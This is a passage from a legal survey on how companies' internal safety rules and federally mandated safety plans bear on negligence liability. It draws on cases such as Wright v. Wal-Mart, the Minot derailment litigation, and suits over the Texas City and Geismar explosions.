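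Justice Boehm, writing for a unanimous court, ordered a new trial because of the added sentence. He pointed out that a shop may write rules for reasons unrelated to safety, such as looking tidy or keeping spills off the merchandise, and may choose to be more careful than the law requires. Even if Wal-Mart had thought its manual described ordinary care, that would not have mattered, because negligence law measures conduct against an objective standard. A careless firm can't escape liability by sincerely believing it was careful, and a firm that sets itself a higher standard still owes only reasonable care. Boehm also thought the rule was useful because it encourages firms to follow best practices "without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm".

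Wal-Mart never disputed that the jury could see the manual, and the court did not fault the instruction's first paragraph, so Wright could use the manual again at the new trial. The opinion also suggests how persuasive such a document can be. During jury selection, Wright's side asked a potential juror how she would feel if she had not followed the handbooks at her own job. She agreed that she would have fallen below what her company considered reasonable. Jurors who have worked under a handbook may well make that inference without an instruction from the judge.

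Courts elsewhere differ on how cautious to be about letting juries consider a company's internal rules. Boehm cited a Florida decision, Mayo v. Publix Super Markets (1997), which lets the jury see the rules but requires an express warning that they are not a legal standard. New York is stricter. Under Sherman v. Robinson (1992), breaking an internal rule that demands more than reasonable care is not even evidence of negligence. That approach is awkward to apply, because the judge must decide what reasonable care required before deciding whether the jury may consider the rule on that same question.

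A larger sample of cases supports the same conclusion. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions in which phrases such as "industry standard" or "technical standard" appeared close to "liability". They reviewed the results by hand and found 107 relevant cases. They summarised the cases and outlined the article, then gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey for them to revise. They concluded that complying with a standard almost never settles a case for the defendant, and that breaking one is rarely enough alone to make the defendant liable. Courts mostly treated standards as a question of evidence, and the parties argued about whether a standard applied to this defendant and this risk, and whether an expert had used it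 properly.

On internal policies, the article relies on a handful of decisions:

- In Saunders v. Consumers Energy (2022), a maritime case in a Michigan federal court, the judge treated the company's internal standards as relevant to whether it had taken due care, but not as binding.
- In Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck (2013), the manufacturer's own documents referred to OSHA rules and private engineering standards. That supported an inference that the manufacturer considered them relevant, even though the parties disputed whether they formally applied.
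- Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp. (2006), a Massachusetts prosecution, arose from a death caused by a truck that reversed without the back-up alarm its owner's policy required. Hurwitz and Lu cite it for the point that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when it increases the risk.

These decisions fit well with Wright's case, but the survey cannot show how often internal policies change a result. Its search terms targeted industry standards, so it would have found cases about company manuals largely by chance, and it does not count outcomes. It is therefore a more reliable guide to the arguments lawyers make about standards than to how often those arguments succeed. It also contains at least one garbled citation. One footnote cites a Michigan decision called "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to combine two cases from other courts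 that the article cites separately elsewhere.

Plaintiffs have also tried to turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty by arguing that the firm undertook to protect them. Such a claim typically requires proof that someone relied on the undertaking, or that the firm's conduct increased the risk. In 2017, in litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, a federal court in Kansas rejected the argument that the company took on a duty by agreeing to follow an industry policy. The plaintiffs had suffered only financial losses, so the decision is a weaker guide to cases about injuries. But a firm that merely announces good intentions has probably not assumed a duty to everyone who might benefit from them.

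### What changes when a regulation requires the plan

OSHA's lockout rule required the refinery to adopt its pump procedure, so the mechanic's lawyer could argue that the refinery broke the rule by letting the crew skip the draining step. Because the rule lists no steps for this pump, a court can find out what the refinery had to "use" only by reading the refinery's document. In a state where breaking an OSHA rule is negligence per se, the violation would make the refinery negligent, and jurors would not need to ask whether a careful refinery might have done the job differently. On this view, the regulation incorporates the refinery's procedure, much as other regulations incorporate private engineering codes by telling firms to comply with them.

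In most states, an OSHA violation is only evidence of negligence, so the argument has less effect. The jury learns that the refinery broke a federal rule as well as a company rule, but it still decides what a reasonable refinery would have done.

The regulation does answer one of Boehm's points. A lockout procedure exists to protect workers, not to keep the plant tidy, so a missing step is better evidence about safety than a housekeeping lapse would be. But the refinery could still have written a stricter procedure than reasonable care required, and the regulation does not by itself turn an objective standard into a subjective one.

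The refinery would also object that no public body chose the step. Negligence per se makes most sense when a legislature or agency has considered a particular precaution and required it. OSHA never considered whether this casing needed draining. Hurwitz and Lu note a similar limit in the case law, that when a statute sets a standard that is not very concrete, a violation may only inform the court's judgment.

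The mechanic can reasonably reply that OSHA did decide that workers are safer when everyone follows a written procedure suited to the machine. A mechanic who opens a pump relies on colleagues having closed the valves that the procedure lists. It also seems odd for the refinery to complain that a court has held it to its own engineers' judgment. The refinery's better argument is that engineers make mistakes and procedures go out of date. Negligence per se would usually prevent the refinery from arguing that another method was just as safe, which is harsh if the method is required only by a document that the firm could have changed the week before.

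Another objection is that the public never saw the procedure. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule binds anyone, whereas a plant manager can approve a procedure in an afternoon. The objection is weak coming from the refinery, which had the text in its own files, but stronger as a point about who makes the law. PSM requires employers to consult employees when developing hazard analyses and the rest of the program, but gives people who live near the plant no such right.

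The most serious problem with letting a firm's own plan set the legal standard is that firms would be treated unequally for the same conduct. Suppose one refinery's manual requires testing relief valves every year, while another's requires it every three years, as a published code allows. Both go two years without a test. If each manual sets the legal standard, only the refinery with the stricter manual is negligent as a matter of law. The objective standard in Wright's case exists to prevent that result.

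Yet the law does sometimes impose different standards on different firms. In Saunders, the judge treated the company's internal standards as mere evidence but gave greater force to a condition in its permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that regulates construction in navigable waters. Breaking that condition supported a finding of negligence per se. A permit binds only its holder, so the company's neighbour might have faced a different condition or none. The important difference is that a public authority issued the permit, whereas no official approves a refinery's lockout procedure before the refinery starts using it.

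Some breaches would not prove negligence even if a court accepted the whole argument. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a practitioner injured a patient while practising medicine without a licence. New York's highest court refused to infer negligence from the missing licence, because a violation must have a logical connection with the alleged carelessness. A refinery that followed every step of its procedure but forgot to certify the annual inspection would be in much the same position.

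The incorporation argument is therefore more convincing about whether a firm violated the regulation than about whether it was unreasonable. The word "utilized" would mean very little if an employer could ignore its own procedure and still comply. But that doesn't mean a reasonable employer had to follow every step in the procedure.

### Mine ventilation plans

Coal mining law goes further, at least when the government is enforcing it. The operator of every underground coal mine must adopt a plan for ventilation and for controlling methane and dust, and a federal official must approve it. In *Zeigler Coal Co. v. Kleppe* (1976), the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether inspectors could enforce the contents of such a plan.

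Zeigler ran a mine near Madisonville, Kentucky. In November 1973, apparently at the agency's suggestion, its plan was amended to require fire retardant on the wood in doors and other ventilation controls from the start of 1974. On 25 January an inspector found three untreated doors and gave the company six days to fix them. Each door needed about four hours of labour once the paint was available. The work was still unfinished after two extensions, so on 1 February the inspector ordered the miners out. Zeigler finished the doors, and the mine reopened four hours later.

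The company had a strong textual argument. The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 allowed an order of this kind only for breach of a "mandatory health or safety standard". The Act defined such standards as those Congress had written into it and those the government later adopted through an elaborate procedure that included consulting industry and labour. Zeigler's plan fitted neither description. The company argued that if inspectors could enforce the plan anyway, they could bypass the procedure by insisting that operators put new requirements into their plans.

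Judge Wilkey conceded that a literal reading of the Act favoured the company, but rejected it because it would also have made many of the government's own regulations unenforceable. He disagreed with the government's lawyers that an approved plan nobody carried out was equivalent to no plan, because he thought that merely working through a mine's ventilation problems could lead an operator to make it safer. But Congress had passed the Act after the 1968 disaster at Farmington, West Virginia, and he concluded that it wanted more than paperwork. He was writing shortly after explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky had killed 26 people. The court held that inspectors could generally enforce a properly adopted plan as they would a mandatory standard.

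Wilkey answered the worry about bypassing the procedure by limiting what a plan may contain. It must concern ventilation, methane or dust and address the mine's particular conditions. The agency may not use it to impose a requirement that would suit nearly every mine. An operator that considers a term improper can refuse to adopt it and contest it at a hearing. Fireproofing wooden doors looks like a fairly general precaution, but Zeigler had never disputed that it was reasonable. Wilkey therefore had no difficulty holding the company to a plan to which the operator had "freely put his name".

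This reasoning bears on the objections in the refinery case. Wilkey treated the operator's choice of terms as a reason to enforce them. He also saw the plan's purpose as accounting for differences between mines, since a gassy mine and a dusty one need different precautions. Administrative law judges have since cited the decision to support enforcing approved plan terms as though they were statutory safety standards. Operators have cited the decision's limits, as in a 1985 case before the federal mine safety review commission (FMSHRC), where one objected that a plan provision ignored the particular conditions at its Carbon County No. 1 Mine.

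A mine operator has limited freedom to choose what goes in its ventilation plan. In 2013 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against the operator Mach Mining. According to ISHN's *MSHA gets final word on ventilation plans, court rules* (2013), the court held that a district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration has broad discretion to reject a proposed plan, as long as the decision is not arbitrary. A ventilation plan is therefore more like a permit than a company manual. Medical device specifications approved by FDA are a similar mix of the two.

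Zeigler's case is weaker authority in a negligence suit because it decided what an inspector could enforce under one statute, and nobody had sued for an injury. A court could accept that a plan binds the operator in its dealings with the government and still let a jury decide whether breaking the plan was careless. An OSHA procedure also lacks the government approval that the mine system depends on. The decision does support the more modest claim that when a rule requires a firm to adopt a plan, the firm usually has to carry it out.

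### The Minot derailment

Railway law expressly addresses injury suits because of an accident in North Dakota. On 18 January 2002, a Canadian Pacific freight train derailed beside a residential neighbourhood just outside Minot. Five tank cars released more than 220,000 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, a gas that burns the eyes, throat and lungs. One person died and more than 300 were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the derailment on an "ineffective" inspection and maintenance program that had not found and replaced cracked joint bars, the steel pieces that hold sections of rail together.

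The track was continuous welded rail, for which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had chosen management-based regulation. Its rule required each owner to "have in effect and comply with written procedures" for installing, maintaining and inspecting the rail. The FRA left the details to the railways because it considered an effective method more important than a uniform one.

Residents sued for negligence under state law, but their claims faced preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, states could regulate a railway safety matter only until the federal government issued a rule "covering the subject matter". The Supreme Court had held that this limit also applied to negligence suits. In *Mehl v. Canadian Pacific Railway, Ltd* (2006), the federal district court in North Dakota dismissed a class action over the derailment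 as preempted. Chief Judge Hovland relied on earlier decisions of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. One, *St. Louis Southwestern Railway v. Pierce* (1995), barred a claim about a train that exceeded the railway's own speed limit but stayed below the federal one.

A year later, in *Lundeen v. Canadian Pacific Railway Co* (2007), the federal district court in Minnesota dismissed 31 more cases. The plaintiffs argued that a rule telling railways to write their own procedures was too general to displace state law. Chief Judge Rosenbaum disagreed, reasoning that the FRA had studied the problem and decided that flexible plans were the best solution, and that he had no authority to judge whether that solution was adequate. The plaintiffs also pointed out that Canadian Pacific had not submitted its procedures to the FRA by the time of the accident, but Rosenbaum held that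 preemption depended on whether a federal rule covered the subject, not on whether the railway had complied with it.

The result favoured the railway. Its duty to write and follow a plan was enough federal regulation to block the residents' suits, but the residents could not sue if the railway failed to do so. Courts had also held that the Act gave injured people no federal claim. The government could still impose civil penalties, but these would not compensate anyone in Minot.

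Congress responded to the Minot dismissals by changing the law later in 2007, as the Minnesota Court of Appeals (2014) explained in a case about a railway crossing. The new subsection (b) of 49 U.S.C. § 20106 protects three kinds of state damages suit from preemption. Clause (A) covers failures to meet a federal standard of care set by regulation or order. Clause (B) covers a firm's failure to follow "its own plan, rule, or standard", if the firm created it "pursuant to" a federal safety or security regulation or order. Clause (C) covers breaches of certain compatible state rules. Congress applied the subsection to pending state claims over events on or after 18 January 2002, the date of the derailment. Under subsection (c), the section creates no federal right to sue.

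Canadian Pacific challenged the retroactive amendment, but in July 2008 the Eighth Circuit applied it in *Lundeen v. Canadian Pacific Railway Company* and sent the cases back to state court. The railway then petitioned the Supreme Court, questioning whether Congress could overturn a final appeals court judgment or use a "clarification amendment" to dictate the result of a pending case (Canadian Pacific Railway, 2009). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* instead described the amendment as a new law applying to cases still on appeal when Congress passed it. The Supreme Court did not take the case.

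The amendment has changed the question courts ask. After a Norfolk Southern train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the railway tried to have residents' claims dismissed as preempted. Harris (2024) reported in *Norfolk Southern Loses Bid to End East Palestine Crash Lawsuit* that Judge Pearson refused because the plaintiffs sought to enforce duties that federal regulations had already established. She held that even where a regulation covered the railway's conduct, a claim could proceed if the conduct violated the regulation. Rosenbaum had considered such a violation irrelevant. Pearson's ruling concerned duties in the regulations themselves, so it illustrates clause (A) better than clause (B).

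### What the railway clause does for a plaintiff

Clause (B) removes a defence without settling whether the railway was negligent. A plaintiff still needs a claim under state law, and the state decides whether violating the plan is negligence per se or only evidence of negligence. Consistent with this, the FRA writes in its summary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) that section 20106 "permits" state-law suits over a railway's violation of its own plan, but it does not describe the violation as proof of fault.

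The words "created pursuant to" also exclude purely voluntary rules. The speed limit in Pierce would qualify today only if the railway had adopted it under a federal regulation or order. The difference between a voluntary policy and a required plan can therefore determine whether a suit against a railway can proceed, although in an ordinary negligence case it affects only the weight of the evidence.

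Clause (B) also doesn't help someone whose complaint is that the plan was too weak. If Canadian Pacific's crews skipped inspections that its procedures required and that would have found the cracked joint bars, the clause fits the residents' case well. But if the crews fully followed poor procedures, they complied with the plan, and the residents would need clause (A) or (C). The Safety Board's word "ineffective" could describe either situation.

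The clause supports the incorporation argument in one way and weakens it in another. Congress plainly saw nothing unfair in letting a jury consider a firm's breach of a plan that it had been required to write. But Congress listed the firm's "own plan" separately from the "Federal standard of care". If a rule requiring a railway to comply with its procedures already made each procedure part of the federal standard, clause (B) would add nothing to clause (A), and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. Congress may have repeated itself to be safe, since it called the subsection a clarification and was responding to judges who had just dismissed the Minot claims. Even so, the separate listing makes it somewhat harder to argue that a required plan automatically becomes federal law.

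The Occupational Safety and Health Act contains no equivalent of clause (B), and its savings clause does not mention employers' own procedures. The mechanic at the refinery would therefore be wise not to rely only on the document. The mechanic can use the missing step to show that the refinery violated OSHA's duty to use its procedure. An expert could then testify that careful refineries drain a pump casing before opening it, which would give the jury a reason to find negligence even in a court that follows Wright's case.

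## How have process safety records been used in refinery and chemical plant explosion suits?

Plaintiffs in explosion suits have used process safety records mainly to prove what a company knew about a danger and how long it left the danger in place. These records can be extensive, because PSM makes a plant record its hazards, changes, repairs and audits over many years. Workers used such records to win two jury verdicts over a 2013 explosion in Geismar, Louisiana. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the best-documented example, led to about 4,000 claims, but BP settled nearly all of them, so courts issued almost no rulings.

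Plaintiffs can use different records to support different parts of their case. If a hazard analysis describes the danger, managers can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If the analysis team's recommendation is still unresolved years later, the plaintiff can argue that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. A missing management-of-change review is itself a breach of PSM. An audit that repeats an earlier audit's finding makes it harder for the company to blame an isolated lapse. The hearsay rule, which keeps many out-of-court statements from juries, seldom blocks these documents, because courts generally admit a company's own statements when its opponent offers them.

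### The Texas City file

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes petrol components. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that cannot issue fines, reconstructed what happened in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The crew pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The start-up procedure required them to send liquid on to storage, but an operator had closed the valve. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, while the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The liquid then overflowed into a pipe, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

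All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum beneath the stack. Because they were not BP employees, their families could generally sue the company for negligence.

The closed valve resembles the undrained pump casing because in both cases the crew skipped a written step and an accident resulted. BP could not have escaped liability by blaming the operators, because an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work. Plaintiffs still had good reason to examine management's conduct, because Texas allows punitive damages for gross negligence, which requires actual awareness of an extreme risk, and the operators did not know that the tower was overfilling. The plant's history was better evidence of awareness. Most earlier start-ups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower, and the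 stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery before 1999, investigated these events. The CSB also found that outdated procedures had led operators to believe they could alter or ignore the steps.

The trailer records are more damaging. BP's policy required a management-of-change review, including a hazard analysis, before anyone placed a trailer. In September 2004 a team reviewed a double-wide trailer and correctly noted that it would be within 350 feet of two process units. Because the trailer would be that close, the team had to do a further siting analysis using a workbook inherited from Amoco. Nobody on the team knew how to use the workbook, so they instead attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured the trailer's distance from a warehouse. Early in 2005 BP added nine more trailers without any review.

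These breaches would have been easy to prove, but causation was less certain. Placing a trailer closer than 350 feet required an analysis but was not forbidden. The workbook was less protective than the industry guideline it was based on, and even that guideline set no minimum distance. BP could therefore have argued that a complete review would have approved the same location. For the first trailer, a plaintiff could have answered that the procedure barred staff from making a change until they had resolved every action item from the hazard analysis. Two items were still open on the day of the explosion, yet contractors had occupied the trailer since November. If BP had followed the rule, the trailer would have been empty unless someone had resolved both items first.

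The hazard analyses raised a different problem, because the company had judged the tower safe by relying on instruments that it did not properly maintain. The 1993 analysis of the unit listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a separate safety review relied on them to conclude that overfilling was not a credible scenario. Yet the refinery left the instruments off its list of critical equipment, and technicians told investigators that they had no written procedures for testing them. On the day of the explosion, the level transmitter gave a false reading and the backup alarm failed. A jury would not need much engineering knowledge to see the inconsistency.

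Some of the records would have helped BP. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. BP's lawyers could have used that history to argue that the regulator had accepted the equipment. The plaintiffs could have replied with a 2002 proposal by BP's engineers to connect the system to a flare, which BP rejected in favor of a cheaper option. The proposal would have made it difficult to claim that nobody had thought of a safer design, although rejecting an expensive precaution isn't always negligent.

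The CSB also described a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off on requirements they had not met. Maintenance staff could close a job in the computer system before finishing the work. A completed form was therefore weak evidence that BP had done what it recorded, and a plaintiff could use discrepancies between the forms and the actual work to challenge the company's other records.

### Proving the case without the investigators' report

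A plaintiff could not have read the CSB's account to a jury, because the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6)(G), bars the Board's "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" from being admitted as evidence or otherwise used in any damages suit arising from a matter in its report. Congress imposed a similar restriction on accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Minot derailment. The usual justification is that investigators learn more if witnesses and companies do not see them as working for one side of a lawsuit.

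The bar covers the Board's report but not the underlying events or the company's documents. Lawyers for an injured contractor could ask BP to produce every change review for the ten trailers, then show the jury the single unfinished form. They could question the unit's superintendent under oath about whether he had approved it, and an engineer could testify about what a proper siting analysis would have considered. The Board's report can still help the lawyers decide which records to request. An expert witness who relied on the Board's conclusions would invite an objection, so it is safer for the expert to work from the original data.

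This makes a suit more expensive. The CSB reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews at Texas City, and a plaintiff's lawyer has to repeat the relevant part of that work. But plaintiffs have managed without the CSB's reports. The leading Texas City death case settled four months before the CSB published its findings, and the first Geismar jury returned its verdict about three weeks before the CSB released its final report.

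### The Rowe documents and the value of a settlement

Eva Rowe's parents, James and Linda, died in the Texas City explosion. Her suit originally sought $1.2 billion, and by November 2006 it was the only death case still heading for trial. Days before opening statements, she settled for an undisclosed sum and $32 million in donations to health care, training and safety education, as CNNMoney (2006) reported.

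The settlement also made internal BP documents public, which few personal injury settlements do. The first set detailed what people inside the company had known about problems at the refinery, according to *First batch of BP refinery explosion documents released as part of settlement* (2006), an Associated Press story published by News On 6. Rowe's law firm posted the files online. *Rowe Web site about BP safety going offline* (Galveston County Daily News, 2007) reported that the site would close for a month while lawyers selected a jury for the next cases, presumably to keep potential jurors from reading it. Other plaintiffs could have requested the same records in their own suits, but the release let them see what to ask for.

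The later cases followed a similar course. Convenience Store News' *BP Settles Four Blast Cases* reported that the first suits to reach trial settled after three weeks, on confidential terms. By then, BP had resolved 1,600 claims and another 1,200 were pending. In another trial, the remaining four plaintiffs settled in the ninth week, leaving seven of the roughly 4,000 claims unresolved, according to Convenience Store News' *Remaining Four BP Trial Plaintiffs Settled*.

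BP accepted responsibility for the explosion and set aside more than $2 billion for the lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *BP Pays $13M to Settle Texas Refinery Safety Probe* (2012). The average of about $500,000 per claim isn't very informative, because a reserve is not the same as money paid and the claims ranged from deaths to much less serious injuries. The total shows that BP preferred paying to letting juries decide, but not whether a Texas court would have treated a PSM violation as negligence per se, or which document worried BP's lawyers most. A company that expects to lose on ordinary negligence and fears punitive damages has every reason to settle before a judge rules.

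### Geismar: a hazard recorded as fixed

The Geismar cases did reach juries. Williams Olefins ran the plant, which had two reboilers (heat exchangers that help separate chemicals). Normally one operated while the other was idle. Around 2001 the company added valves that could cut a reboiler off from its pressure-relief system. If the idle reboiler's contents heated up while its valve was closed, the pressure would have no safe outlet.

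The company's records trace what happened next:

- In 2006 a hazard analysis recommended that the company consider locking open at least one valve on each reboiler.
- In 2008 an engineering contractor warned that the reboilers would need extra protection unless the valves were sealed open.
- In 2010 the operations department reported that it had carried out the recommendation.
- In 2012 an employee updating the plant's diagrams noted that only the working reboiler had its valve sealed open. Managers approved the form.

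On 13 June 2013 a worker trying to solve a problem with the working reboiler opened a valve that sent hot water to the idle one. Liquid trapped in the idle reboiler expanded, and the vessel burst and exploded. Two employees died and another 167 people reported injuries, most of them contractors working on a plant expansion. CSB (2016) traced the accident to failures in change review, hazard analysis and procedures over the previous 12 years.

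These records would be close to ideal for a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case, because they describe the hazard and the fix and include a later notice that the fix was incomplete. But Louisiana law can treat a plant owner as the employer of its contractors' workers, in which case workers' compensation is normally their only legal remedy. To sue such an owner, an injured worker must prove an intentional act, meaning that the owner either wanted the injury or knew it was "substantially certain" to follow. Some decisions hold that breaking a safety rule is not enough by itself, according to Louisiana Advocates (2021), a magazine for the state's trial lawyers.

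Williams argued that the same records disproved intent. It said management had accepted the recommendation and believed that the operations department had completed it, so the missing seal was a mistake in the field. It also said the explosion could happen only if the idle reboiler contained liquid, its relief path was blocked, and someone sent heat to it. The reboiler had run in that condition since 2001 without hurting anyone. In July 2016 a trial judge accepted the argument and dismissed a claim by a contractor's pipefitter before trial.

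Juries then heard other workers' claims over the same explosion. LexisNexis' *Workers Injured In Chemical Plant Explosion Obtain $30 Million Verdicts* (2016) reports that lawyers for four contract workers showed that many audits and safety meetings had addressed the reboiler hazard without resolving it. They also argued that the company had known it would be safer to shut the plant down during construction. In September 2016 the jury awarded $13.68 million, or about $15.46 million with interest, and found that the defendants had known with substantial certainty that such an event would happen. It put 95% of the fault on the parent, Williams Companies, and 3% on Williams Olefins. After the trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer accused the parent of trying to shift blame onto a "shell company", according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards $13.6M in Williams Olefins Louisiana Plant Explosion Case*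 (2016). The jury's division of fault probably also mattered for the compensation defence, which is typically strongest for the company that engaged the contractors.

The day before the second trial, the Williams companies admitted liability and waived their legal defences. The parties still disputed damages and whether SABIC, a Saudi company that owned one-sixth of the plant, was at fault. SABIC said it had nothing to do with the explosion. In November the jury put 16% of the fault on SABIC, found that it too had known with substantial certainty that the explosion would occur, and awarded four workers $16.1 million, or $18.5 million with interest. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Williams planned to appeal.

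The pipefitter lost again in December 2018, when a Louisiana appeal court agreed that management had known about the hazard but found no proof that it had known an explosion was substantially certain. In *Higgins v. Williams Energy Partner, L.P* (2019), the Supreme Court of Louisiana reversed that decision in a single paragraph in March 2019. It held that the evidence left a genuine factual dispute about whether the company had committed an intentional act, so the claim could go forward. A month later, other workers suing over the same explosion relied on that ruling to revive their claims.

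The order gives little guidance because the court did not identify the document that created the dispute. From the record, I think it was probably the 2012 diagram. If managers understood what they were approving, they could no longer have believed that the 2010 repair was complete. If they signed without noticing, the form shows carelessness, and workers' compensation law protects employers from suits over carelessness. An open recommendation would have been worse for Williams than one wrongly marked as finished, because the false entry gave the company an innocent explanation, at least until someone recorded that the entry was wrong.

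The same argument came up in a later case about burns at an Equilon refinery, which reached the Louisiana Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal in 2025. Equilon argued that the injured workers could not prove the company knew it was "inevitable" that hot steam condensate would fall on them. Parker (2025), describing what appears to be the same case, reported that the workers relied on past incidents and the company's failure to repair its equipment. Records of past incidents are strong evidence that a company should have acted, but they do not easily prove that it regarded the next injury as inevitable.

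### Citations and lawsuits take separate courses

A regulator's case over an explosion can end differently from the victims' suits. On 2 April 2010 a heat exchanger ruptured at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the fire killed seven workers. The state's Department of Labor and Industries, which enforces workplace safety there in place of federal OSHA, cited Tesoro for 39 wilful and five serious violations and proposed a fine of $2.39 million. Tesoro appealed, and in 2017 an appeals judge proposed throwing out the citations. The families pursued separate claims and settled.

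A refinery may have been careless even if a citation against it fails, and a settlement does not prove that the citation was sound. The state had to prove that Tesoro violated particular rules, while a family suing a worker's own employer in Washington must prove deliberate intention to injure. A citation is only an accusation until the employer accepts it or a tribunal upholds it, so a trial judge may well keep a contested one from the jury.

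Even a very large penalty may not establish that a company broke the rules. OSHA alleged 301 wilful violations at BP's Texas City refinery, and BP paid $21 million. But the two sides reached an agreement when OSHA issued the citations, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2010), so no judge had to decide whether each violation had occurred. BP's guilty plea in October 2007 to a Clean Air Act felony, which carried a $50 million fine, was potentially more useful to plaintiffs, since courts normally allow a civil plaintiff to use a defendant's guilty plea as an admission. By 2010, federal process safety fines at the refinery totaled about $137 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and none of that money compensated the injured.

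### Was the equipment covered at all?

Companies often argue first that PSM never applied to the equipment that failed. If this defence succeeds, the missing hazard analysis or change review was not a violation, and the plaintiff must rely on ordinary evidence of carelessness.

The leading decision on this point concerns a steam boiler at a refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma. In September 2012, workers were restarting the boiler after maintenance when too much natural gas entered its combustion chamber. The boiler exploded and killed two employees. OSHA cited the company for PSM violations, and the company argued that the boiler, which held water, was not part of a dangerous chemical process.

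PSM defines a "process" to include "any group of vessels which are interconnected", and also separate vessels located where a dangerous chemical "could be involved in a potential release". The company argued that the condition about a potential release applied to both groups, so OSHA had to prove that this boiler could cause a catastrophic leak. In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC*, decided in 2019, the Review Commission rejected that reading. It reasoned that the repeated word "which" set up two independent tests, and that the boiler met both:

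- Pipes carried fuel gas to the boiler from two covered units and returned steam to them. An indirect connection was enough, even though the boiler itself held no threshold quantity of a listed chemical.
- The boiler stood about 100 feet from a reactor column. The explosion had thrown a ladder and a platform 40 feet into an operators' shelter, and an expert testified that it could have been worse if the boiler had been making steam.

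The Commission also rejected the company's claim to an exemption for fuel used only in the workplace. It held that the exemption covers only uses unrelated to the process, such as heating a building. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed in October 2020 because the boiler was interconnected with a covered process.

Industry lawyers quoted in an article on Husch Blackwell's website objected that almost everything in a refinery is connected to something else. One called the decision a "gotcha" because companies had understood that utilities such as boilers fell outside PSM. But Richard Fairfax, a former OSHA enforcement director, wrote in Safety+Health's *On Safety* that the agency had always enforced the rule this way. The rule's text supports the Commission's reading fairly well, but the complaint that companies lacked notice is somewhat persuasive in a damages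 suit where a violation is negligence per se. It is much like Chief Judge Campbell's objection in Pratico's case.

Coverage also matters less to a plaintiff who has good company records. Suppose the Commission had ruled for Wynnewood, but the refinery's own start-up procedure had required workers to clear gas from the boiler before lighting it. An injured contractor could still have offered the procedure as evidence of what the refinery considered careful, much as Wright used Wal-Mart's manual. The contractor would have lost only the argument that federal law required the refinery to follow the procedure.

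In the same decision, the Commission refused to treat several violations as repeat offences, because the earlier ones came before the refinery changed owners in 2011 and different people now controlled safety decisions. That ruling affected the penalty, but it would not stop an injured person from arguing that the new owner had inherited the plant's files and should have read them.

### Neighbours and EPA's companion rule

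The Texas City explosion damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away, and officials ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors. Residents like these have trouble relying on OSHA's rules, which exist to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program (RMP) rule, 40 CFR Part 68, imposes many of the same duties to protect the public outside the plant, so residents fit much better within the class of people it is meant to protect.

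But Congress limited this law's use in lawsuits too. Section 7412(r) of the Clean Air Act, which authorises the RMP rule, provides that nothing in it creates "any liability or basis for suit for compensation" for injuries from accidental releases. Courts could disagree about those words much as they have about OSHA's savings clause, so a neighbour suing the company would be safer offering an RMP violation only as evidence of negligence, alongside the company's own records.

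EPA expanded its Risk Management Program rule in 2017, cut back many of those changes in 2019 and restored or extended many of them in 2024. On 24 February 2026 it proposed another reversal in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), the proposal would change 14 substantive areas of the rule, and most of the lawsuits over the earlier versions remained pending but dormant. EPA took comments until 11 May. In August, Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule later in the year. The 2024 version stays in place until a final rule takes effect.

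One target of the proposal is the requirement that certain plants analyse safer technologies and alternatives. Such an analysis could give a future plaintiff the kind of document that BP's engineers produced in 2002, when they proposed a flare and the company chose a cheaper option. If EPA drops the requirement, some plants will never write one, and neighbours who sue will have to use experts to prove that a safer design was available.

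## When does a lockout failure let an injured worker sue the employer?

A worker caught in a machine that nobody locked out normally receives workers' compensation and cannot sue the employer, even if OSHA has cited the employer for the violation. The main exception is for injuries that the employer intended, and states define intent differently. An employer in New Jersey may face a suit if it knew that an injury was virtually certain. Ohio generally requires proof that the employer meant to hurt someone. West Virginia's statutory test has five elements, one of which is breaking a specific safety rule.

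### The compensation bargain

Under workers' compensation, an employee hurt at work receives medical care and part of any lost wages without having to prove that anyone was careless. In exchange, the employee gives up the right to sue the employer for damages, including those for pain and for the rest of the lost wages. This rule, called workers' compensation exclusivity, protects even careless employers, because all employers also pay for injuries that were nobody's fault.

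Justice Long explained in *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery Co., Inc* (2002) that a New Jersey worker can lose workers' compensation benefits by wilfully failing to use a safety device that the employer supplied and required, and that an employer loses its protection from suit if it commits an "intentional wrong".

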